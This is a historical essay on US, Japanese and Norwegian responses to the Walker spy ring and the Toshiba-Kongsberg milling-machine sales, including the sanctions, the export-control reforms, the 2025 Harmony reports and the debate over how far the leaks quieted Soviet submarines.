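The US Navy changed its security rules within weeks of John Walker's arrest in May 1985. In June Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that he would soon withdraw 10 per cent of the Navy's security clearances, and eventually half, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Inspectors would begin random searches aboard ships and in buildings where staff handled classified papers. Commanders had to check the reliability of the people who controlled secret documents and enforce an existing rule that two people be present when those documents were destroyed.

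Strictly enforcing that rule would have hampered Michael Walker, who hoarded papers from the Nimitz that he was supposed to destroy. Random searches might have worried his father, John Walker, in San Diego, where he carried papers past Marine guards, but in Norfolk he was a courier with authority to take documents out of the building.

### Fewer people with access

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a similar cut across the whole Defense Department and its contractors, because he thought that too many people had clearances they didn't need. GAO (1987), the audit office of Congress, found that the total fell from 4.1 million in 1984 to 2.7 million in 1986. The Navy's share of the cut looked like this:

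| Navy clearances | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 153,000 | 97,000 | 89,000 |
| Secret | 768,000 | 396,000 | 366,000 |
| Confidential | 2,000 | 163,000 | 158,000 |
| Total | 923,000 | 656,000 | 613,000 |

Lehman got his 50 per cent cut in clearances at the two higher levels, which fell from 921,000 to 455,000. But the total fell by only a third, because the Navy had moved many people down to confidential, the lowest level, instead of removing their access. Downgraded sailors did lose the ability to ask for secret papers. But the cuts would not have affected Walker or his partner Jerry Whitworth, because radiomen who handled cipher keys needed their clearances to do their jobs.

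The cut probably did more good by letting investigators catch up. The department was supposed to reinvestigate everyone with a top secret clearance every five years, but it had suspended these checks from 1981 to 1983 because of a backlog of new cases. It then opened about 27,000 reinvestigations a year for 600,000 people, enough to reach each person once every 22 years. In 1986 it opened 65,700, and only 356,000 people still had top secret clearances, so the interval fell to about five and a half years. GAO's figures don't show whether the investigators found any spies.

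### The Stilwell commission

The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, led by retired general Richard Stilwell, gave Weinberger 63 recommendations that November in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985). The department had classified some 16 million documents in 1984 alone, and the commission thought 100 million was a realistic guess for the total in the department's files. It called the security system "reasonably effective" but listed many weaknesses. Background checks turned up little, officials refused few clearances, and hardly anyone enforced the principle that people should see only the secrets they need for their work.

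Several of the commission's recommendations closely fitted the Walker case. It wanted the department to search bags at entrances and exits, tighten control of copying machines, and stop employees from working alone where top secret material was in use. The department formally monitored the trustworthiness of people with access to nuclear weapons but had no special requirements for people who handled ciphers, so the commission proposed a "crypto-access" programme for them.

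Special vetting might not have stopped Walker, who had passed the psychological screening for work around nuclear weapons. The commission put more faith in lie detectors, which it called the one investigative tool that might have prevented or exposed recent spying. It gave no test results to support this claim, and it complained elsewhere that a lack of firm data had hampered its work. Congress limited the number of screenings each year and did not grant the permanent authority the Pentagon asked for.

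By February 1986 Weinberger had approved 51 of the recommendations at least in part. Many needed only a change of rules, and the department made most of those changes, but the ones that needed money made less progress. According to GAO, the crypto-access programme and wider background checks for secret clearances still had no funds in 1987, two years after Walker's arrest. The crypto-access programme was the one aimed most directly at the kind of material he had sold. The department had removed $22 million for the commission's proposals from its 1988 budget, a sum equal to about a fiftieth of the planned price of one Seawolf submarine.

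A second commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Representative Larry Combest, found much the same weakness in 1997, despite the reforms of 1985. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reports its conclusion that most breaches came from employees who decided to spy years after receiving their clearances. Walker had been in the Navy for 12 years before he went to the Soviet embassy. Screening recruits can't detect decisions they haven't yet made, so the commission wanted more routine checks on current employees. It also wanted the government to classify less information so that it could guard the remaining secrets better.

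### Kongsberg

Norway acted first in the export case. Its prosecutor general ordered a police investigation in February 1987, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The state owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, so the government could also act without waiting for a court. On 29 April it announced the closure of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office. Kongsberg stopped all support for equipment already in the Soviet Union, replaced its chief executive and barred everyone who had worked on sales to the Eastern bloc from future employment.

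The criminal case was much smaller. Police investigated eight people and charged one, a sales manager, with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Norway's time limit for prosecuting export offences was only two years, and it ran out on 4 June, the day after the investigation ended.

Kongsberg had more to fear from Washington. It was developing a version of its Penguin anti-ship missile for the US Navy, and a bill in the House of Representatives would have forbidden the Pentagon to buy it. Wrubel writes that without this contract, Kongsberg could also have lost its customers in Australia, Canada and Spain. The Norwegian government planned to reorganise the company to make only arms and have no Soviet trade. Its arms business survived and is now part of the Kongsberg Group.

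Norwegian politicians had not expected the Americans to be so angry. According to Wicken, Defence Minister Johan Jørgen Holst said he could not remember a comparable case that had caused so strong a reaction from them. Earlier breaches of CoCom's rules had caused little political controversy.

### Toshiba

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, punished the companies before the courts did. It barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Communist countries for a year from 22 May 1987, though it later lifted the ban for exports to China. It also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that was the seller on paper, from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months. MITI sent a warning letter to Wako Koeki, which had brought the parties together.

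Toshiba Machine's president resigned on 15 May. Toshiba, the parent company, had not known of the sale, according to its own inquiry. Its chairman, Shoichi Saba, and its president, Sugiichiro Watari, nevertheless resigned on 1 July, the day after the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products. (Wrubel puts their resignations in May, but the State Department's chronology and the newspaper report that Wrubel cites both support July.) Saba denied that the vote had prompted him to resign, and resignation is a customary form of apology in Japanese business. But given the timing, American pressure was probably part of the reason.

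On 22 March 1988, the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, according to the Los Angeles Times. It sentenced Ryozo Hayashi, who had negotiated in Moscow, to ten months in prison and Hiroaki Tanimura, an engineering manager, to a year, but suspended both sentences. A Foreign Ministry official explained that the two men were first offenders who had acted for the company and not for personal gain. Toshiba Machine did not appeal.

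The fine was about a thousandth of the $17 million price of the four nine-axis machines. The sale itself went unpunished because Japan's three-year time limit for prosecution had passed. With a five-year limit, prosecutors could still have charged the sale of all eight machines when police made the arrests in May 1987, because the first had left Japan in December 1982.

### Congress against the administration

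Neither the milling machines nor their controllers were American, so the companies had broken no American law, but Congress could still punish them by barring them from the American market. Ten members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. On 30 June 1987 the Senate rejected a permanent ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg by 78 votes to 19, then approved Senator Jake Garn's proposal for a ban of two to five years. His proposal covered imports and government contracts, and applied to the parent companies as well as the subsidiaries that had made the sale.

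The affair also strengthened Americans who wanted tighter export controls in general. Earlier in 1987, a National Academy of Sciences report had encouraged those who thought the existing controls hurt American business, but according to Multinational Monitor (1987), the Toshiba case set them back.

The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In a September 1987 statement (Reagan Library), the White House argued that the problem was weak national controls, which only the allied governments could repair. The State Department added in position papers that an ally would have less reason to help expose a breach if doing so led to a costly American penalty, and that other countries might retaliate against American companies. The department also opposed writing down exact standards for allied controls, preferring to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal", because exporters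 could use exact standards as a guide to what they could get away with.

The history of the case only partly supports this argument. Japan did not act until the American press had reported the story, so public anger and the threat of sanctions seem to have achieved what private requests could not. But imposing the sanctions could have endangered Japanese help with future cases. That help was needed because the proof in this case had come from offices in Japan, where only Japanese police could search, and any future case would depend on the same kind of cooperation. By September 1987 Japan had also passed a tougher law, so an automatic penalty would have punished a government that had just done what Washington asked.

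IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and other American companies lobbied against a ban because they relied on Toshiba's parts and products. Apple bought the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba. Toshiba also employed about 4,000 people in the United States. Congressional aides estimated that a ban could cost Toshiba $20 billion in sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*.

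According to that article, Representative Duncan Hunter made a late attempt to revive the anger in March 1988, when he accused Toshiba of illegally selling computer technology to the Soviet bloc. Congressional sources described deals for chip factories in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, but a Pentagon spokesman said that, as far as the department knew, the deals had not taken place.

### What the sanctions covered

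Congress passed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988, with sanctions far narrower than Garn's. President Reagan imposed them by executive order on 28 December (Reagan Library, 1988). For three years, federal agencies could not buy from Toshiba, Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk or Kongsberg's trading company. A separate ban on imports covered only Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company. Officials could make exceptions to both bans, including for defence purchases.

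American shops could therefore keep selling Toshiba's televisions and computers. The import ban on Kongsberg's trading company had even less effect, because Norway had announced the company's closure 20 months earlier. The import sanctions ended on 28 December 1991, but the Customs Service did not remove the regulations until its *Removal of Toshiba Sanction Regulations* (1996).

Congress was tougher on future offenders. The act's standing rule, now in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, applied to foreign companies that broke their own country's CoCom controls after 23 August 1988. If the president found that a breach had substantially improved Soviet capabilities in submarine warfare or another critical field, he had to bar the company from exporting to the United States and from American government contracts for two to five years. He also had to open talks about compensation,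 and the attorney general could sue for the cost of restoring American military preparedness.

A parent company was exempt from the penalty only if it had not knowingly taken part and its home government had effective export controls at the time. The second condition gave large companies a reason to want strict controls in their own countries. Toshiba would probably have failed it in 1983, when Japan's time limit was too short and it had too few licensing officials. The rule had exceptions for spare parts, existing contracts and essential components, so it was less automatic than it first appeared.

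### New controls in Japan and Norway

Japan's new law, passed in September 1987, raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five. It also lengthened the time limit for prosecution to five years and let MITI ban an offender from exporting for up to three years instead of one. The government extended the controls to services as well as goods, which closed a gap, because the buyers of the milling machines had needed engineers to install them.

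MITI increased its licensing staff from 40 to 62 in 1987 and planned to have 103 by the end of 1988, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. The ministry received about 200,000 applications a year, so if all 103 worked on them, each would handle about eight a day, down from more than 20 in early 1987. Exporters now had to submit the original contract. That requirement alone would not have exposed Toshiba Machine, because its main contract and its licence application were both false. Officials screened applications for Communist countries up to three times, and a council of senior officials met every week to decide the most sensitive cases.

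Trade suffered immediately. Applications piled up for months, and Japanese exports to the Soviet Union fell by about 20 per cent. Takashi Murakami, of a semi-official trade association, said that there were hardly any machinery exports in the second half of 1987. Trade fell partly because companies were afraid, not because the law prevented them from trading. An Eastern European trade official complained that Japanese companies no longer wanted any contact with businessmen from socialist countries.

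Critics still thought the system favoured trade, because MITI remained in charge and its main job was to promote Japanese industry. The new law provided for MITI to consult the Foreign Ministry on cases involving national security, but a senior official there said that MITI alone decided which cases to bring. MITI consulted the defence agency only a few times a month. American officials preferred their own arrangement, in which the Commerce, State and Defense departments argued over licences. Having to defend an approval to a sceptical department gave officials a reason to examine the application more closely.

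Japanese officials replied that MITI's attitude had changed. The police said that whenever they used to ask MITI about a suspicious export, it told them the export was within the rules, but that it now cooperated. But Murakami explained that companies worried more about the American reaction than about Soviet submarines. The United States accounted for about 38 per cent of Japan's trade, and the Soviet Union for 1.3 per cent. Companies therefore had a commercial reason to be careful while the United States was paying attention, but their caution could fade once it stopped.

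Norway planned a larger change in its law. The government proposed a ten-year time limit, prison sentences of up to five years, and penalties for accomplices and for negligence. It also wanted to add four licensing officers to the existing six and give customs five to ten export specialists, who could make spot checks. Japan and Norway also offered to help make up for the damage at sea. In July 1987 the American and Japanese navies began joint research on anti-submarine warfare, and Norwegian defence officials discussed similar cooperation with the Pentagon.

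### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members held a special meeting in July 1987 and promised to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement. The committee added military advisers, but it still had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. The important changes were therefore in national laws, just before the Soviet threat faded. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, President George H. W. Bush persuaded the other members to drop many industrial goods from the control lists. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but the American rule on CoCom violations is still in the U.S. Code.

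CoCom's former members kept many of their restrictions until 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them. It covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Under CoCom, one member could in principle block another's sale of a restricted item. Wassenaar's members agree on common lists and exchange information, but each government decides what to license. The arrangement does not target any particular country, and Russia was a founding member. Western governments that wanted to keep sensitive goods from Russia therefore had to rely on their own laws and sanctions, particularly after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

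### Harmony

Russia found a way around those laws to build an Arctic undersea listening network code-named Harmony. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and several newspapers and broadcasters published the story in October 2025. For about a decade, companies in Europe, the United States and Asia had sold sonars, underwater robots, fibre-optic cable and research vessels to a firm in Cyprus. According to ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet*, the equipment was worth more than $50 million and the firm had secret links to a Russian defence contractor. Fast Forward's *Limassol-Based Firm Tied to Russian Scheme to Obtain Western Submarine Technology* identifies the firm as Mostrello Commercial.

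Harmony's sensors lie on the sea floor and listen for foreign submarines approaching Russia's nuclear-armed boats. The network helps to protect the Barents Sea bastion, which the US Navy planned to enter with attack submarines in the 1980s. NV's *Harmony* (2025), citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, compares the network to SOSUS. According to Adnkronos' *Russia has acquired Western technology to protect nuclear submarine fleet* (2025), some of the equipment could work at a depth of 3,000 metres, and ships posing as commercial or research vessels helped to install the network.

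Harmony's buyers lied about who wanted a sonar, so they could let suppliers describe it accurately. For a European supplier, Cyprus was another member of the European Union and hardly a suspicious destination. In the Toshiba Machine case, the sellers did almost the opposite in 1981, when they admitted that the machines were going to Leningrad but lied about what they could do.

CoCom's members had known this trick too, and had a procedure against it. According to Wrubel, the importer's government certified that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its permission, and the buyer declared what they were for. But a certificate of arrival doesn't show where the goods go next, and a front company can lie in its declaration. To stop such a sale, officials have to find out who controls the buyer and, for something like a seabed sensor, check later that it is still where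 the buyer said it would be.

Most published accounts of Harmony draw on the same joint investigation, so they do little to confirm one another. The evidence for the purchases is stronger than the evidence for what they achieved. The reports place the network in the Barents Sea, but investigators only suspect that it extends into the Baltic. The range at which Harmony can detect a modern American submarine is not public.

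## Since 1987: the dispute over how much the leaks mattered

In 1988 Congress punished Toshiba and Kongsberg for helping the Soviet Union make its submarines quieter, although nobody had publicly shown how much they had helped. American officials had disagreed about this since the sale of the machines became known in the spring of 1987, and naval writers still do. The dispute also involves John Walker, because in one common account his spying led the Soviet Union to look for the machines.

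### From Walker to the propeller

*World Naval Developments* (1987), a column in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, gives the most persuasive version of that account. According to the column, Soviet designers had known of Western ideas about silencing for years but had not applied them. Walker's material then forced the Soviet Navy to accept that its submarines were extremely noisy, and the navy began to act. The column suggests this might explain why Soviet buyers sought machines for making propellers when they did.

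This version doesn't require Walker to have sold any drawings of quiet submarines, and there is hardly any evidence that he did. It would also explain why capable Soviet engineers waited some 17 years after Thresher to put their machinery on rafts. The ocean engineer Ira Dyer said that the Soviets had long seemed not to care how much noise their submarines made. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* repeats his remark but still credits the imported machines for the Akula's stealth. If Dyer was right, something must have changed the admirals' minds, and American messages about tracking their submarines could have done it.

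The column also explains why propellers deserved special attention. A yard can fit a new propeller to an old submarine, whereas most other silencing has to be designed in from the start. The column adds that the Soviets didn't need to copy the machines to benefit from them, because one or two could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance. That is plausible, since *Betrayal*, a magazine article in the Reagan Library file, gives 12 propellers a year as the low end of a nine-axis machine's output. At that rate, one machine could have made a propeller for each of the 26 Victor IIIs in little more than two years.

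The link between Walker and the machines is the weak part of the account. *Pentagon delays Toshiba dealings* (Gross, 1987) reports that unnamed Pentagon officials suggested in June 1987 that the ring might have told Moscow that noisy propellers were the main reason the US Navy could detect its submarines. When the ring was exposed two years earlier, senior officials had said that its secrets helped the Soviets operate their submarines in ways that made them harder to find, but they had never mentioned propellers. The officials who spoke in 1987 may have learned more from Walker, who had agreed to talk to investigators, but Gross reports no evidence from them.

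Two years later Wrubel presented the link as fact. One of her two main sources was a magazine story dated four days after Gross's article. The two reporters may well have spoken to the same people, so the stories should not count as independent confirmation.

### Years and billions

The most widely repeated estimate of the damage comes from an anonymous Pentagon source in Tokyo. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* reports that the source described a secret assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and naval intelligence. The assessment found that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to counter the gain. The source didn't explain how the analysts reached either figure.

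The seven to ten years refer to propellers, not to whole submarines. The Navy later said that the Akula had reached its noise levels ten years earlier than expected, but that is a separate figure, which compares the Akula with an American forecast. American forecasts of Soviet quieting had already been wrong in both directions.

Another problem with the cost estimate is that the Navy was already spending heavily on the same task. Spread over 15 to 20 years, $25 billion to $30 billion comes to $1.25 billion to $2 billion a year. According to Wicken, the United States spent or budgeted $15 billion on new ways of detecting submarines between 1983 and 1987, or about $3 billion a year. That spending began before anyone in Washington knew of the sale and before Soviet workers had put the machines into use. To work out what Toshiba and Kongsberg cost the Navy, an analyst would have to separate the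 extra spending caused by the sale from what the Victor III and its successors would have required anyway.

Politicians made simpler estimates of the damage. In July 1987 a congressman told Hajime Tamura, Japan's trade minister, that it amounted to 30 extra submarines at $1 billion each, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Those figures are close to the planned size and price of the Seawolf programme. But an admiral had testified to the Senate about that programme in March 1985, nine months before Kumagai wrote his letter to CoCom, so the Navy can't have conceived it in response to the sale.

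Other estimates vary widely. One newspaper report that Wrubel cites put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. King's College London found allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion and concluded that the true cost was hard to determine. The range is so large that the estimates probably measured different things.

Many of them also had an interest in the answer. The United States was seeking damages from Japan or Norway, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and a high cost estimate strengthened its case. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, and the Navy wanted money for new sonars and submarines. Japanese and Norwegian officials had the opposite interest, since a smaller estimate made sanctions harder to justify.

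Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO specialists had been able to hear Soviet submarines at 200 miles before the sale but only at 10 miles afterwards. Others in Washington maintained that the machines alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level. If that refers to sound power, it is a reduction of 13 dB, which would cut detection range by a factor of 20 under cylindrical spreading. The two claims may therefore describe the same reduction. In the simpler case of spherical spreading, Helms's ranges would require a reduction of 26 dB. Neither claim separates the effect of the propeller from that of the other changes Soviet designers had made.

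### The order of events

The table lists the leaks alongside what Western observers learned about Soviet submarines. The design dates are estimates based on the launch dates. The Sierra and Akula had been launched by mid-1984, so designers must have settled their main features well before then.

| Date | Leaks | Soviet submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | Walker starts selling key lists | |
| Early to mid-1970s | Western firms begin selling the Soviets restricted milling equipment | Probable design of the Victor III |
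| 1976 | | New Deltas prove unexpectedly loud |
| 1978 | | First Victor III deploys |
| Autumn 1979 | Soviet buyers ask for milling machines | |
| Late 1970s to early 1980s | | Probable design of the Sierra and Akula |
| April 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg contracts | |
| 1981 | | US Navy grasps how quiet the Victor III is |
| December 1982 to June 1983 | Nine-axis machines leave Japan | |
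| December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines installed | |
| March 1984 | | Watkins describes hunting Victor IIIs by their blade rates |
| By mid-1984 | | Sierra and Akula launched |
| Autumn 1984 | Nine-axis machines fully tested | |
| September to December 1984 | Five-axis machines installed | |
| February 1985 | | Baggett describes near parity |
| 1986 | | US Navy worries about quieter propellers on a few submarines |
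| April 1987 | | Five Victor IIIs off the American coast are quieter than on earlier visits |

The Victor III went to sea three years before the Toshiba contract and at least five years before the first of the new machines was installed in Leningrad, so the machines can't be the reason it was quiet when it first appeared. The Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki made this point in 1987, writing that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980. A DIA officer told The Christian Science Monitor that many Japanese officers, including specialists in anti-submarine warfare, also doubted that the machines had contributed much.

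The naval analyst Norman Polmar extended the argument to the Sierra and Akula classes. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped to quiet them, because both were in the water by mid-1984. According to Kumagai, who accompanied Toshiba Machine's technicians as an interpreter, the machines were not ready for full use until that autumn.

Polmar's argument is stronger for the first submarine of each class than for later ones. Shipyards went on building Akulas into the 1990s, and even the first could have received a new propeller later. Two of the machines were also in place by December 1983, and workers may have cut usable propellers on them before the final tests. But only a few months after those tests, Vice Admiral Lee Baggett told the Senate that the Akula was close to parity, and the machines had hardly had time to contribute to a submarine he could already assess.

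The dates fit better with the idea that the machines improved submarines already in service. According to *Betrayal*, reports of "far quieter" propeller sounds from a few Soviet boats worried the Navy in 1986. In April 1987 five Victor IIIs took up positions between Connecticut and Virginia for a mock attack that Soviet submarines had practised before, and this time the Navy found them much harder to follow. New propellers from Leningrad could explain both reports. But Soviet yards built Victor IIIs over many years, so the five may have been newer than the boats that came before, or they may have had other repairs.

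Wicken repeats a more striking story, in which American submarines followed a noisy Soviet submarine to its port and found it considerably quieter when it came out again some time later. Comparing the same submarine before and after gives better evidence than comparing different submarines. But the politicians who told the story did not name the submarine or give a date, and a submarine in a shipyard may get new bearings and freshly balanced pumps as well as a new propeller.

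The machines may not all have gone to the same place, either. American officials believed that the four nine-axis machines were at the Baltic Shipyard, which, according to The Christian Science Monitor, built only surface ships. Kumagai thought that only two were there and that the other two had gone to the nearby United Admiralty Shipyard, which built submarines. He recalled that Soviet technicians watched the foreigners work by day, repeated the work nearby at night, and came back exhausted in the morning. If he was right, the Soviets hid half the equipment from foreigners, which makes more sense for submarines than for merchant ships. But the machines' location doesn't prove how the Soviets used them, because a yard can send propellers elsewhere.

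### American officials disagree

In 1987 senior US officials gave different explanations for why Soviet submarines had become quieter. Navy Secretary John Lehman said shortly before leaving office that the Walker ring was responsible "in no small measure" for teaching the Soviets the secrets of quiet submarines. According to Wicken, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other Pentagon leaders put more weight on the milling machines.

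Officials also contradicted one another about when Soviet submarines became quieter. In September 1987 a government source told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines had begun to go silent only after the Toshiba machines were installed. But in 1984, before the machines had passed their final tests, Admiral James Watkins had told the Senate that the Victor III was quieter than the Navy had estimated. The Los Angeles Times reported that by March 1988 American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Christian Science Monitor reported that other Pentagon officials were still saying the technology had greatly improved Soviet submarines.

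Part of this disagreement may come from loose wording. An official who said that "the submarines" became quiet after 1984 may have been thinking of their propellers, while Watkins was describing submarines whose machinery had become quiet but whose propellers could still be heard. Both could have been right. But the difference mattered to Congress, which was deciding on sanctions, because a milling machine could be responsible only for the quieter propellers.

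### The propeller and the machinery

A propeller milling machine can help reduce only propeller noise. Quieting the pumps, generators and gears takes rafts, flexible pipe connections and better-made machinery. A propeller mill cannot make these, or the coatings used on the hull.

Building quiet submarines also takes a habit of checking everything, which a machine cannot supply. When the American submarine USS Gurnard was surprisingly noisy in the 1960s, engineers found no flaw in its design. According to a passage Cote quotes, they traced the noise to many small imperfections in contractors' equipment, which the shipyard had not checked well enough. The remedy was strict, expensive quality control at both the yard and its suppliers. The Soviet Navy had more trouble imposing such standards because Soviet yards belonged to powerful ministries of their own.

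Specialists disagreed about whether the propeller or the machinery was the more important source of a submarine's noise. Norman Overway, the civilian head of the US Navy's submarine propeller branch, told Stars and Stripes (1987) that most of the low-frequency sound of a cruising submarine comes from its propeller. Wicken read Norway's chief of defence as taking nearly the opposite view. The chief had written in 1985 that modern diesel submarines were too quiet for passive sonar alone to be enough. Diesel submarines also have propellers and hulls, so Wicken concluded that it must be machinery noise that makes nuclear submarines detectable. The comparison is imperfect because a diesel submarine running on its battery usually moves slowly, so its propeller makes little noise.

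Both men could be right, but about different submarines. Suppose a submarine's machinery radiates 140 dB and its propeller 130 dB, for a total of 140.4 dB (these figures are invented). A new propeller that is 10 dB quieter lowers the total by less than half a decibel, because nearly all the sound comes from the machinery. But if the designers first reduce the machinery noise to 120 dB by mounting the machinery on rafts, the total falls to 130.4 dB, most of it from the propeller. The same new propeller then lowers the total by more than 7 dB, to 123 dB.

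| | Old propeller (130 dB) | New propeller (120 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery without rafts (140 dB) | 140.4 dB | 140.0 dB |
| Machinery on rafts (120 dB) | 130.4 dB | 123.0 dB |

In this example, the propeller gets almost none of the credit for the quieting if it is fitted before the rafts, and a good deal if it is fitted after them. No single percentage is correct, because most of the propeller's benefit depends on the rafts. The same arithmetic makes the claim of a twentyfold reduction very doubtful. For a new propeller alone to cut a submarine's total sound power to a twentieth, the old one must have produced at least 95 per cent of it. That might be true of a fast submarine whose propeller was cavitating hard, but it is unlikely for one on a slow patrol with noisy gears and pumps.

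It also offers an explanation that doesn't involve Walker for why Soviet trade officials sought machines to cut propellers in 1979, a year after the first Victor III deployed. Once designers had quieted the Victor III's machinery, the propeller would have become one of the loudest things left on the submarine, and they could have learned this from their own measurements.

Cote's reading fits this sequence. He thinks that Soviet designers probably first adopted rafting with the Victor III, and that the imported machines then let them make the swept-back propellers that weaken blade-rate tonals. The Akula combined rafting with these propellers. Watkins's testimony of March 1984 supports the claim about rafting. The claim about the propellers is less secure. Cote's source for the machines' effect is another naval writer, not a measurement of an Akula's propeller, and the first Akula was launched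 so early that it is doubtful that Toshiba's machines cut its original propeller. French machines already at the yard might have done so.

### What Soviet engineers did themselves

Polmar thought the main explanation was that the Soviets had put a great deal of time, effort and money into their submarines. In his view, American officials were looking for "any excuse" other than that. He listed improvements to the propeller, the mountings of engines and auxiliary machines, and the flow of cooling water through the pumps and seawater around the hull. American experts told The Christian Science Monitor that spying and leaked technology might have encouraged some of this work, but that it was already well under way.

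Parts of the US Navy held a similar view. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, testified that Soviet advances in quieting, hull strength, speed and diving depth were "by and large not stolen or bought" from the United States. Naval intelligence attributed the new submarines to Moscow's determination to close the technological gap, and said the Soviets had been steadily narrowing it since the Victor III. These statements are especially valuable because the officials could have blamed the leaks for the Navy's shrinking lead.

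Changes in Soviet shipbuilding support the same conclusion. Soviet yards launched only 20 new submarines from 1980 to 1983, but by Wicken's count seven new classes appeared between 1981 and 1985. The US Navy thought Moscow had decided around 1980 to build fewer but better submarines. If so, the yards were under less pressure to build the same noisy design as fast as possible. That pressure had probably been one reason earlier submarines were loud.

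The Russian noise specialist whom Rule quotes also thought the main problem was inside the hull. He blamed the delay on gear factories, whereas the milling machines in Leningrad made propellers.

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) described the change as a long series of small steps that together halved the noise every three years. Between the arrival of the Yankees in 1968 and the launch of the first Akula in 1984, that rate would have reduced the noise by about 16 dB if it refers to sound power, or 32 dB if it refers to sound pressure. Miasnikov estimated that the Akula was 25 to 30 dB quieter than the Yankee. Gradual improvement might therefore account for the whole difference or for little more than half of it. The less it accounts for, the more of the reduction could have come from a sudden change in the late 1970s or 1980s, whether through a new Soviet programme or imported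 tools.

Wicken quotes an unnamed American specialist who credited the Soviets with the quiet propellers. He said the design and engineering were "the real breakthroughs", not the milling. Wicken adds that experts in Norway, and probably in the United States, thought the Soviets could have made quiet propellers with simpler equipment. The Americans themselves still did much of the work by hand. After they cast a propeller and removed the surplus metal with a computer-controlled machine, workers finished the surface and checked the dimensions.

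### How a leak can help without supplying a design

The best reason to think the machines mattered is that making propellers by hand is slow. The Norwegian government and the director of FFI argued that Kongsberg had helped the Soviet Union make many quiet propellers, not learn how to make one. A few skilled workers could have equipped the newest of the Soviet Navy's roughly 300 submarines, but with automatic machines the navy could improve the rest much sooner.

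This claim is more modest than the one Congress heard, and more credible, because Norway's government accepted that the extra capacity was a serious military matter even though it had every reason to play down what Kongsberg had done. But Jarl Johnsen, an FFI researcher who advised the Norwegian committee on the technical damage, said publicly that the Americans were exaggerating. Specialists at Norway's technical university backed him, although the head of the committee softened his remarks.

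Polmar's forecast was close to the Norwegian government's. He expected the machines to cause "lots of problems" in the long run, because the Soviets would be able to make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and perhaps make them quieter. Paisley also made an exception for production technology, which he thought the Soviets had improved with Western help. But how much the added capacity mattered depends on how many submarines received new propellers. The Soviet Union collapsed only seven years after the five-axis machines began work, and a navy about to scrap dozens of old nuclear submarines had little reason to refit them all.

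Paisley's other exception was acoustics, where Walker's material could have mattered. The ring could have affected Soviet priorities without telling designers anything about rafts. An admiral who read that the Americans had followed one of his missile submarines for weeks would have a strong argument for demanding quieter ones.

The dates allow this, since ten years passed between Walker's visit to the Soviet embassy and the first deployment of a Victor III, long enough for a navy to receive a warning, change a design and build a submarine. The loud Deltas of 1976 don't rule it out, because they were an enlarged version of an older design. But ten years also left time for many other influences. Robert Morse had told Congress in open session in 1965 that careful engineering made American submarines quiet, and Soviet crews had their own sonar recordings. The KGB also shared Walker's material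 with so few people that designers may never have seen it.

The Toshiba machines probably had little effect on when the first quiet Soviet submarines appeared. They more likely helped with later submarines and with new propellers for existing ones, though perhaps by only a few decibels, and only on submarines whose machinery was already quiet. Walker's spying could have mattered more, because an earlier decision to start quieting submarines would have affected everything that followed, but it could also have had almost no effect. In either case, Soviet engineers did most of the technical work.

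### Records that would narrow the range

Dates can rule out a cause, as with Toshiba's machines, which came too late for the first Victor III, but they can't show that a possible cause had any effect. Physics can put an upper limit on how much a propeller could have reduced the noise, but only with figures for the rest of the submarine. Most of the official statements came from people who were asking for money, sanctions or leniency. A historian would need the measurements and the records of decisions to go further.

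Some of the Russian record is already in print. A reviewer for the Naval Submarine League writes that the magazine *Taifun* has published what are in effect design histories of most Soviet submarine classes of the Cold War. There are also histories of the organisations that developed the sonars, reactors and weapons. The reviewer complains that Polmar and Moore used only a few such sources. These histories could show when designers decided to put the Victor III's machinery on rafts, and perhaps why. If they decided before Walker's first deliveries, or for reasons unconnected with American tracking, the case for his influence on the Victor III would fail.

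If the decision came later, the KGB's files on who received Walker's material would be the next place to look. If a report on American tracking reached the Soviet navy's shipbuilding department shortly before a new requirement for quietness, that would be strong evidence that the material influenced the requirement. Records showing that the material never left a small circle of intelligence officers would be almost as strong evidence that it did not.

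The production records of the Leningrad yards could show which machines made which propellers, and for which submarines. They would settle whether the nine-axis machines were used for the submarine fleet at all, and how much of the work the French machines had already done. In Washington, the secret assessment by the DIA and naval intelligence should explain what the figure of seven to ten years meant.

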